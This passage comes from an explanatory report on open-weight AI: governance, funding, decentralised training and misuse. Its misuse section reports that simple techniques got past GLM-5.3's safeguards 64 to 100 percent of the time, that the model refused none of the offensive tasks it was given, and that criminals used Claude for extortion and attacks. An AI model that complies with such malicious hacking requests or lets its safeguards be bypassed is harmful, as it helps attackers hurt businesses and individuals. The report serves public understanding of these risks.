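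Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said that he had no power to cut off new tokens, and that he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's subnets because they weren't running. The sales affected the subnets' supply just as anyone else's would, he said, and came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant. He did not answer Dare's claim that he effectively controls the three-person group that approves upgrades.

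Outsiders can't easily tell who was right. But even by Steeves's account, a large holder can change a project's income by selling tokens, without a vote and without breaking any rule. Holders therefore have unequal power even though every token carries the same rights. The users of Covenant's models had no formal part in the dispute, although they could lose a service because of it.

Few other AI developers have tried this kind of governance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly by blockchain researchers, says that decentralised governance has "yet to see real adoption in the mainstream AI community". It also warns that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised only in name.

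### Owners who supply the data

Members of a Vana data collective have more specific rights. When a developer proposes a model, they decide whether to contribute their data and on what terms others may use the model. Their share in the model is supposed to pay them each time someone uses it. Winn reports that more than 140,000 people pooled their Reddit data for a model that writes Reddit posts, and that they kept ownership of the model. Winn relies on Vana's co-founder, Anna Kazlauskas, for this account and does not report what anyone earned.

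In Hansmann's terms, these people are suppliers. They resemble the wheat farmers, whose cooperatives often share out votes and income according to how much each member delivers. That can be a fair way to sell wheat or data, but suppliers want a high price for what they sell, while the model's users want it to be cheap and honest. People who once wrote Reddit posts own the Reddit model, but its users could include a company that wants to fill Reddit with fake reviews.

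The payments may also be small. Vana's supporters often mention Reddit's $60 million deal with Google in 2024 for its users' posts, from which the users got nothing. But Reddit had more than 70 million daily users at the time, so splitting the whole sum among them would have given each less than a dollar. Kazlauskas argues that a large pool is worth much more than its members' separate contributions. Even then, many members may value the right to refuse a buyer more than the money.

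### Who decides in open projects

Most open projects have no tokens, and their developers make the important decisions. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. Some projects were controlled by a single company, while others were loose groups of volunteers. A small, selected group usually did the early work. Many more people joined after the release, when they could test the model, adapt it or report problems.

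By then, the developers have already chosen the data and decided what the model is for. Outsiders who want the next version to be different have to persuade the developers, and they may not stay long enough to do so. Earlier research reviewed by Linåker and colleagues found that many people gather around a new model but soon leave for a newer one, and that they mostly ask for documentation, support or wider access.

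BLOOM, the volunteer model from 2022, shows that a large group can take part from the beginning. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries worked on it. The company Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French government subsidised the supercomputer time. A newer project, Marin, has done its research in public from the first day and lets outsiders propose changes to the code. But the café owner could not review training code. These projects give a say to users with the skills to contribute, who are a small and unusual group.

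### Consulting people who own nothing

A developer can also ask ordinary people how its model should behave without giving them any ownership. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023 in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative of the population in age, sex, income and region. The participants used an online platform to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions, contributing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes.

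The researchers kept the statements with broad support, combined similar ones and turned them into a list of principles. They then trained one small model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's own. (Apertus's developers also used a written charter of values.) The two lists overlapped by about half, but the public's list put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test that covered nine social characteristics, such as age and religion.

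This approach might also reduce flattery, because people who prefer flattering answers about their own lives may still vote for an honest chatbot when choosing a rule for everyone. The experiment did not test that. Its participants could not make Anthropic use the results, though the company later added a principle about disability rights to Claude 3. Anthropic also chose the participants, the questions and the method for turning statements into principles, all of which could have influenced the outcome.

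Wikipedia's editors have much more power, although they don't own Wikipedia either. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, runs the servers. Volunteers write most of the rules about content and try to settle disputes by discussion, in which the quality of an argument is supposed to matter more than the number of people who support it. They also choose the administrators who can block people and delete pages, and they elect a committee to settle the worst conflicts.

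The editors have this power largely because the foundation needs their unpaid work and they can take the text elsewhere. In 2002, many Spanish-speaking contributors left to start their own encyclopedia, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertisements, which it never has. In 2025, the foundation paused a trial of AI-written summaries after editors objected. Chatbot users can leave too, but a company that loses a few thousand of them still has the people who make its product.

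Feldman and colleagues want AI to follow Wikipedia's example, but Wikipedia's editors are a tiny fraction of its readers. Some readers might have liked the summaries, but nobody asked them to vote. A volunteer-run chatbot could have the same problem if the people willing to spend time debating its rules wanted something different from other users.

### Foundations and trusts above companies

OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors but give some control to people who are supposed to protect a wider mission. Both are public-benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

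In October 2025, OpenAI completed the conversion that Feldman and colleagues had expected. Its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26% of the new company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, so it has much more control than its stake alone would give it. In agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI also promised that directors would consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security.

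Foundations can run companies well. Hansmann cites research on Denmark, where companies controlled by foundations made up half the value of the stock exchange and seemed to perform as well as the others. But he notes that a foundation may come to see its company mainly as a source of income. OpenAI's foundation has a valuable stake in the company, so it gets richer when OpenAI makes more money from its users, for instance through advertising. Sanders and Schneier raised the same objection to governments owning shares in AI companies.

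Legal control can also fail under pressure. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. The board could not keep the company together without Altman, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, avoids one of these conflicts because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to gain, over time, the right to choose a majority of the company's directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the trust is weakest in a serious conflict with investors.

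Neither arrangement gives users a vote. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity and Anthropic's concerns humanity's long-term benefit, so directors who took these missions seriously might sometimes have to put third parties ahead of paying customers. Users also cannot enforce the missions in court. Both companies are registered in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit.

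## Who pays for open AI, and can it keep up?

Companies pay for most of the open models people use, because giving those models away helps them sell something else. Their best open models are about three months behind the best closed models. Governments, charities and volunteers have built open models too, but those are much further behind, partly because it is hard to raise money for something everyone can have for free.

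### Why a model that everyone wants may never get built

Suppose a non-profit could build an open model for $50 million, and the model would be worth $10 to each of 10 million people. If each person gave $5, the non-profit could build it and each of them would come out $5 ahead.

Now the non-profit asks the café owner for her $5. If enough other people give, she can download the model even if she doesn't. Her gift makes a difference only if the fund would otherwise fall short by $5 or less, which is so unlikely that she is better off keeping her money. Everyone else can reason the same way, so the model may never be built. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

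A public good like this is worth building when the benefits to everyone, added together, exceed the cost:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ > *C*

The model is worth *b* to each of the *n* people and costs *C*. Someone acting alone will pay for it only if *b* is greater than *C*. Here *b* is $10 and *C* is $50 million, so no one will pay for it alone.

A government can get around this by taxing everyone $5. The non-profit could also promise to refund all gifts if it missed its target. Donors would then no longer risk wasting money on a failed project, but they would still be tempted to let others pay.

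Sometimes one party gains enough to pay for everything. If a chip maker expected the model to bring in $60 million of extra profit, it would build the model by itself, and 10 million people would use it for free. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that groups with one such member are much more likely to get what they need. But the chip maker would build whichever model sold the most chips, and users might prefer a different one.

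### Overuse and upkeep

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize for showing that communities can look after shared resources without a private owner or a government in charge. Villagers in Törbel, Switzerland, for example, shared a summer pasture for centuries. Each villager could graze only as many cows there as they could feed through the winter.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified what long-lasting arrangements like this had in common. They had clear limits on who could use the resource. Their rules suited local conditions, and users could change them. Members monitored each other, punished small offences lightly and settled disputes cheaply. Governments let them run their own affairs, and the larger systems had several layers of organisation.

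Many of Ostrom's rules exist to prevent overuse of a shared resource, such as a pasture where every extra cow leaves less grass for the others. Downloading a model doesn't make it any worse for other users, so there is no reason to ration downloads. The rules would be better suited to the computers that run the model, because those can get overloaded.

A published model still needs upkeep, but Ostrom's solution is hard to copy. Farmers who shared irrigation canals had to help maintain them, and other farmers could fine or cut off anyone who refused. An open project cannot cut off people who have already downloaded its work.

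Open-source software shows how much can depend on a few people. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source programs once would cost about $4 billion. If every company that uses them had to write its own versions, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. The larger figure probably overstates the value, because companies would buy some of the software from one another. But 5% of the developers produced 96% of the estimated value. When one of those developers is exhausted, as the maintainer of xz was, the problem affects thousands of companies that don't know about it.

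A language model costs more to maintain than other software. A good program can last for decades with small repairs, but newer models usually overtake a language model within a year, and by then it also lacks information about recent events. The non-profit in the example would have to raise its $50 million repeatedly.

### Why companies give models away

Nvidia has a commercial reason to publish open models, because their users need chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic buy many of Nvidia's chips but are trying to depend on it less, so the users of open models could become its main customers. Cloud companies such as Amazon have a similar reason to publish models, because they rent out the computers that run them.

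Some companies support open models because they buy AI. Replit, which sells a tool for building software, signed the July 2026 letter on open weights. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

Chinese developers can release open weights to reach foreign businesses that would never send their data to a server in China. Their government also encourages open releases. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" at a conference in Shanghai, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

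These motives can change, as Meta's did. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta could afford to publish its Llama models because its business didn't depend on selling access to AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. When Meta released Muse Spark, its leading model, in April 2026, outsiders could use it only through Meta's service, according to data from the research group Epoch AI.

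People who had built products on Llama could keep their copies, but they could not download Meta's best new model. Most of them could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek, so the change did limited harm. Companies can also return to open weights, as Mozilla reports a major American lab did in the summer of 2026.

Users would suffer much more if many developers stopped publishing at once. Most of the popular open models are Chinese, and Fierce Network reports that China's Ministry of Commerce is considering export controls on model weights. Under such controls, foreigners could still use new Chinese models through a hosted service but could not download them. A single government could therefore end most of the supply of new open models, though models already released would remain available.

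### The accusation against Moonshot

Distillation lets one developer benefit from another's spending. If Moonshot trained its model on Claude's answers, Anthropic's customers helped pay for a model that Moonshot gives away.

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier model* (2026). He said Moonshot had built an internal system to collect answers on a large scale and had kept changing how it gained access to avoid detection. Moonshot denied distilling Fable.

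The White House objected to covert copying that broke Anthropic's terms of service, not to distillation as such. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation, used to make smaller and more efficient models, "plays a vital role" in open innovation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called Anthropic's position hypocritical because the company trains its own models on other people's work without asking them.

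Even if the accusation is true, K3 is unlikely to be just a copy of Fable. Raschka's figures imply that Claude Fable 5 went on sale around 9 June. The government's order took it offline from 12 June to 1 July, and K3 came out on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had access earlier, it had less than three weeks to collect Fable's answers. That is long enough to gather many worked examples for post-training, but probably too short to shape the pretraining of a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Mozilla notes that K3 also went straight to first place in a test where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it.

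But if open models in general depend on distillation, they can stay close behind the closed leaders but can't replace them. Closed companies could widen the gap by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. If they failed to stop the copying, they might keep their best models for a few trusted customers, or earn less from each new model and invest less in the next. Either would leave open developers with less to copy. Users of open models would therefore have a stake in the closed companies' profits.

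### Training on scattered computers

Decentralised training could replace one rich sponsor with thousands of small contributors. The main technical obstacle is the speed of their internet connections.

In the usual training method, many computers each hold a copy of the model and read different text. After every step they exchange and combine their adjustments so the copies stay the same. Inside a data centre, fast cables make this quick. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. For a model with 671 billion weights, each exchange would take about eight days. Training would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years.

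The computers can save most of that time by exchanging adjustments less often. With a method called DiLoCo, each computer trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its combined adjustments, which cuts communication by up to 500-fold. Their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the finished model is slightly worse. The quality gap widens with the number of participants, and Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 of them would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

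Participants can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how the company Covenant AI combined both ideas to pretrain a model with 72 billion weights:

1. Each participant trained its copy alone for 30 steps.
2. It then picked out the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 and rounded each to one of four values.
3. It uploaded those changes, and saved the rest to add to its next update.
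4. A checking program tested a sample of the updates to see whether they improved the model, and chose which ones to use.
5. Everyone downloaded the chosen updates and applied their average.

The compression made each upload about 146 times smaller. Since participants also uploaded only once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than they would have with the usual method. With that reduction, a home connection could upload all the changes for the 671-billion-weight model in about seven months, although each participant would also have to download everyone else's changes.

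Anyone could join Covenant's training run without permission and earn tokens on the Bittensor network. But participants were expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centres, so few small-business owners could have contributed. Bittensor's governance is also far from democratic.

The table compares the largest decentralised training runs with some others. The number of calculations in a run is roughly six times the number of weights in use, multiplied by the number of word fragments read.

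| Model | How it was trained | Weights in use | Word fragments | Computing, compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Over the internet | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 1/19,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 1/8,000 |
| Consilience (Nous Research), early version | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1/1,050 |
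| Apertus 70B, first version | Public supercomputer | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 1/80 |

xAI released Grok 4, a closed model, in July 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of the computing it used is speculative. The largest models of December 2026 have probably used more.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. The early version of Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing, though Lidin and colleagues describe that project as still under way. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as much text as Covenant-72B, scored 65.6%. So the best decentralised model of early 2026 had caught up with a good corporate model from three years earlier. Part of that progress may come from better training data, because the teams used different text.

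Decentralised training runs have been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest corporate ones. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the networks would struggle to attract enough chips. At its peak, the protein-research project Folding@home had more computing power than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A network of that size could train a model on the scale of the original 2023 GPT-4 in 100 days.

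Spreading the work doesn't make it free, either. Contributors still have to buy chips and electricity, and most will expect something in return.

The company Pluralis Research hopes that contributors can own models together and earn money from them. According to *Agora* (2026), the company trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. Each contributor held only one part of the model, and nobody ever had all the weights. Since nobody could download a complete copy, contributors could charge for the model's use and share the income.

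This would reduce free-riding by making the model less open. The café owner could not run such a model at home, keep an old version or move it to another host. She would depend on the contributors' network much as ChatGPT's users depend on OpenAI, unless she owned a share and her vote could influence decisions.

### Public and charitable money

Taxes are the traditional way to pay for public goods, and Apertus is the best-known language model that relies on them. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre provided more than 10 million hours of chip time for Apertus and related research, according to Swisscom (2025). If renting such a chip costs about $2 an hour, that time is worth some $20 million. The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities behind Apertus, also paid for the work, and Swisscom, a telecommunications company, contributed. The electricity for training cost over a million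 Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*.

Apertus's developers accepted limits that companies often avoid. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including older copies of those sites. They also trained the model to be less likely to repeat its sources word for word. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English. These choices protect writers and serve speakers of smaller languages, but Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, whose team has adapted Apertus, says giving up data affects a model's abilities.

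The team also wrote a charter of values for the model to follow, first called the Swiss AI Charter and now the Apertus Charter. It draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building, and the team used another language model to judge whether Apertus's answers on sensitive topics fitted those values, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*. Users can read the charter and decide whether they agree with it, but a Swiss preference for consensus won't suit everyone. For example, someone asking whether to leave a bad business partner may not want a neutral answer.

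Apertus has some uses where openness and privacy matter more than ability. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a company, and journalists at the Basel news site Bajour use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to CSCS (2026). Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads in the first year, but the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside organisations or projects running it.

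The same article quotes an estimate that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025. Version 1.5, from July 2026, reasons better and can interpret images. But the Zurich agency Liip, which tested it for answering citizens' questions, had not yet used it for clients. Liip's main concern was that the answers did not always stick to the sources.

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says that it "is not about competing with frontier models". That makes sense for a research project with a small budget, but a public option would have to compete with those models.

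American non-profits depend more on donors, including companies. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2, which makes OLMo. In 2025 the National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $75 million for open models, and Nvidia promised support worth $77 million. Marin, another fully open project, is training its largest model on computing power from a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. The model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them at a time. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that pretraining was due to finish on 1 December.

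This run will use about 200 times less computing than Grok 4, but anyone could watch it live. The team also published a prediction of the finished model's score on one test, so outsiders can check how well the team understands its methods. Several of the most open American projects would be in trouble if Nvidia and the Huangs lost interest, however good their motives may be.

Current AI is trying to raise money on a larger scale. It launched in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments from funders including the French government, Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation (Current AI, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership*, 2025). France provided €100 million. The group hopes to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years, but a later Next Web article, *$400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind is building AI's 'public option'*, still put the total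 at just over $400 million.

That money has to cover datasets and tools as well as models. It is a thousandth of the $400 billion that, according to a headline in Forlini's newsletter, Amazon and Microsoft are spending on AI. But adapting a model is much cheaper than training one. Petersen reports in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* that Current AI and its partners built the chatbot, Alpha Chat, on top of Apertus in seven weeks.

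### How far behind, and how much cheaper

Raschka's figure of three months for the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed leaders depends on the date. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no stronger open model had appeared. The gap shrinks with each big open release and then grows until the next. Most of the major releases Raschka names were between two and six months behind at launch, with no steady trend.

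Other measures put open models further behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open developers may have trained their models, intentionally or not, on material close to the public tests. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

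The gap also depends on the job. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of professional work such as reports and analyses, so graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts in an extremely long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. A lawyer with thousands of pages of evidence would notice that difference, but the café owner with a six-page business plan would not.

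Price may matter more to her. In September, the best open model came within two points of Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price, according to Mozilla's figures. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are fast and capable enough for routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

Software developers have responded to these prices. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion word fragments a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. However, those two figures are about five months apart. They also exclude people who chat in the ChatGPT app, as do OpenRouter's rankings. Businesses still pay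 for the best closed models, and Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year.

Low prices make open models harder to fund. A host can offer a published model without having paid to train it, so competition among hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. That leaves little for the developer that paid for the training. Moonshot's licence for K3 places conditions on large hosts, which give the company a way to recover some of its costs. But the stricter such licences become, the fewer hosts will compete, and the more users will pay.

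## Does openness spread misuse?

Anyone, including criminals, can download a published model. Whether a release makes other people less safe depends on what the model can do and what criminals could already do without it. Open models have made it much easier to produce images of child abuse. The best recent open models also make some hacking easier, though there is little evidence yet of how much damage this has caused. Closed systems have also caused harm, sometimes because their developers made mistakes.

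The victims of misuse are often users themselves. Suppose a thief gets an AI agent to break into the company that handles the café owner's card payments. The agent has done what the thief asked, and the café owner, who may use the same model for her accounts, loses a week's takings. A model that only does what each user wants can't protect her, whoever owns it.

### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what people could do without it. If a model gives someone instructions they could have found with a web search, it adds little risk. Anyone who warns about a release should therefore name a specific threat, work out how much harm existing tools and defences allow, and show what the model changes. They should also consider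 how defenders could respond, and state their assumptions.

Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose thieves with existing tools would break into 200 small firms next year, and a new open model would raise that number to 260. Defenders use the model too, and fix flaws that would have let the thieves into 40 of those firms. The total is then 220, so the marginal risk of releasing the model is 20 break-ins. If defenders protected 80 firms instead of 40, the total would be 180, and the release would make small firms safer overall.

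In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to estimate how much open models add to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testers have since learned much more about cyberattacks, especially from one Chinese model.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety testing. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that during training Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but that the model's ability to build attacks improved more than the company intended. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an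 open release.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it would screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. It can screen and monitor only its own service, and people who download a model can remove its built-in safeguards.

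The table compares the new model with its predecessor and with closed models. The first two rows come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, and Anthropic's results in the third row come from *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Attacking hardened software, with credit for partial success | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
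| Taking full control of a program | 0% | 4% | 6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as the closed models at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. Its largest gains over GLM-5.2 were in exploiting them, which is the more dangerous skill.

Anthropic's own assessment, published on 29 September, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April because of the model's hacking ability. In one test, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

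Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it could also help defenders.

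Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers think open ones are dangerous, but other testers agreed with it about GLM-5.3's ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. The security firm Irregular found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks and completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result of any open model Irregular has tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that Z.ai did not immediately reply to a request for comment on Irregular's findings.

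Japan's AI Safety Institute, which does not sell AI models, also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### How long defenders have

Closed models usually gain a hacking skill before open models do, which gives defenders some time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same skill. In July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this gap at four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

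The lower figure comes from the 70 short tasks on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company.

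Cost matters too, because a criminal can repeat an attack that usually fails. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, the rate for GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's test, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 72% (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The real chance is probably lower, because a model that fails on a difficult flaw is likely to fail on it again.

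### GLM-5.3's marginal risk

Criminals already had GLM-5.2 before August, and its safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks, according to CAISI. They could also misuse closed models, at the risk of losing their accounts. GLM-5.3 therefore helps them only to the extent that it outperforms both GLM-5.2 and whatever they could get from closed models without being caught. In Anthropic's harder test, GLM-5.2 had no successes and GLM-5.3 had four in a hundred. The increase is small, but it means some attacks GLM-5.2 could not complete are now possible with a model nobody can withdraw.

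GLM-5.3 is also hard to run because it needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A teenager couldn't run it on an ordinary laptop, but an organised gang could rent a suitable server.

Defenders gain a cheap tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Z.ai released a service called OpenVuln that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A bank could also run the model on its own servers to check its software without showing anyone the code. However, large defenders already had a tool as good. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The defenders who gain most are those Anthropic did not select, such as small payment companies and volunteers who maintain free software.

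After finding a flaw, defenders have to fix it and install the fix on every machine, while an attacker needs to find only one machine without it. This gives attackers an advantage in the first weeks after an open model is released, but it should shrink as defenders catch up. Nobody has good enough figures to say whether the release does more harm than good over a year.

Strong open models differ in how dangerous they are. In July, the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on the 41 flaws used in one of Z.ai's tests. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of success, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had the same score for general ability, so neither that score nor whether a model is open is a good guide to its hacking skill.

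### Crimes on the record

These tests measure what a model can do, but to cause harm a criminal has to use it successfully against a real victim. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. He had even argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

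A rush of reports of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called Black October. By 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He expected an expensive change in how people maintain software rather than a collapse of public infrastructure. He also pointed to a web page, built by Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, that could steal files from Firefox users. An attacker would still have to lure victims to such a page.

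The reports are hard to interpret. People found and reported those flaws, as defenders are supposed to do, and may have used closed models to find many of them. But publishing a flaw also shows attackers where to look.

The lack of recorded crimes is weaker evidence of safety for open models than it would be for closed ones. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November, it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic knew about these attacks because it could examine how people used its service. If the same people had run GLM-5.3 on their own server, no AI company would have had a record of what they did.

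Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals' private use of AI models could change cybercrime. He thinks most criminal groups don't depend on any single difficult task and would gain more from agents that helped with many tasks, including breaking into a network and spreading through it. On this view, a fairly good model that criminals can run unobserved may be more dangerous than a better one that a company monitors.

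The public cases so far involve both open and closed models. In July 2025, Ukraine's cyber-emergency team found malicious software that used one of Alibaba's open Qwen models to generate its commands. The software used a copy hosted by Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. The same year, the security firm Cato Networks examined two criminal chatbots sold under the name WormGPT. One ran on Mistral's open Mixtral and the other on xAI's closed Grok.

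### Sexual images of real people

The evidence of harm is much stronger for child abuse imagery. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, counted 20,254 AI-made images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged 2,978 to be illegal in Britain. The charity found that offenders relied mainly on Stable Diffusion, an open image model they could run offline, where no company could detect them. In 2025 it found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos, up from 13 the year before, but those totals don't show how many came from open models.

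Offenders could already alter photographs by hand, but this took skill and time. With an open model, one person can make thousands of abuse images of a real child. Defenders gain almost nothing from having the same model, because making other images doesn't repair the harm. The added risk from openness is therefore much clearer here than in hacking, where software owners can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws.

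Closed image models can also cause this kind of harm when their makers allow it. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Users needed no technical skill, and many of the images appeared in public, where the victims and people they knew could see them.

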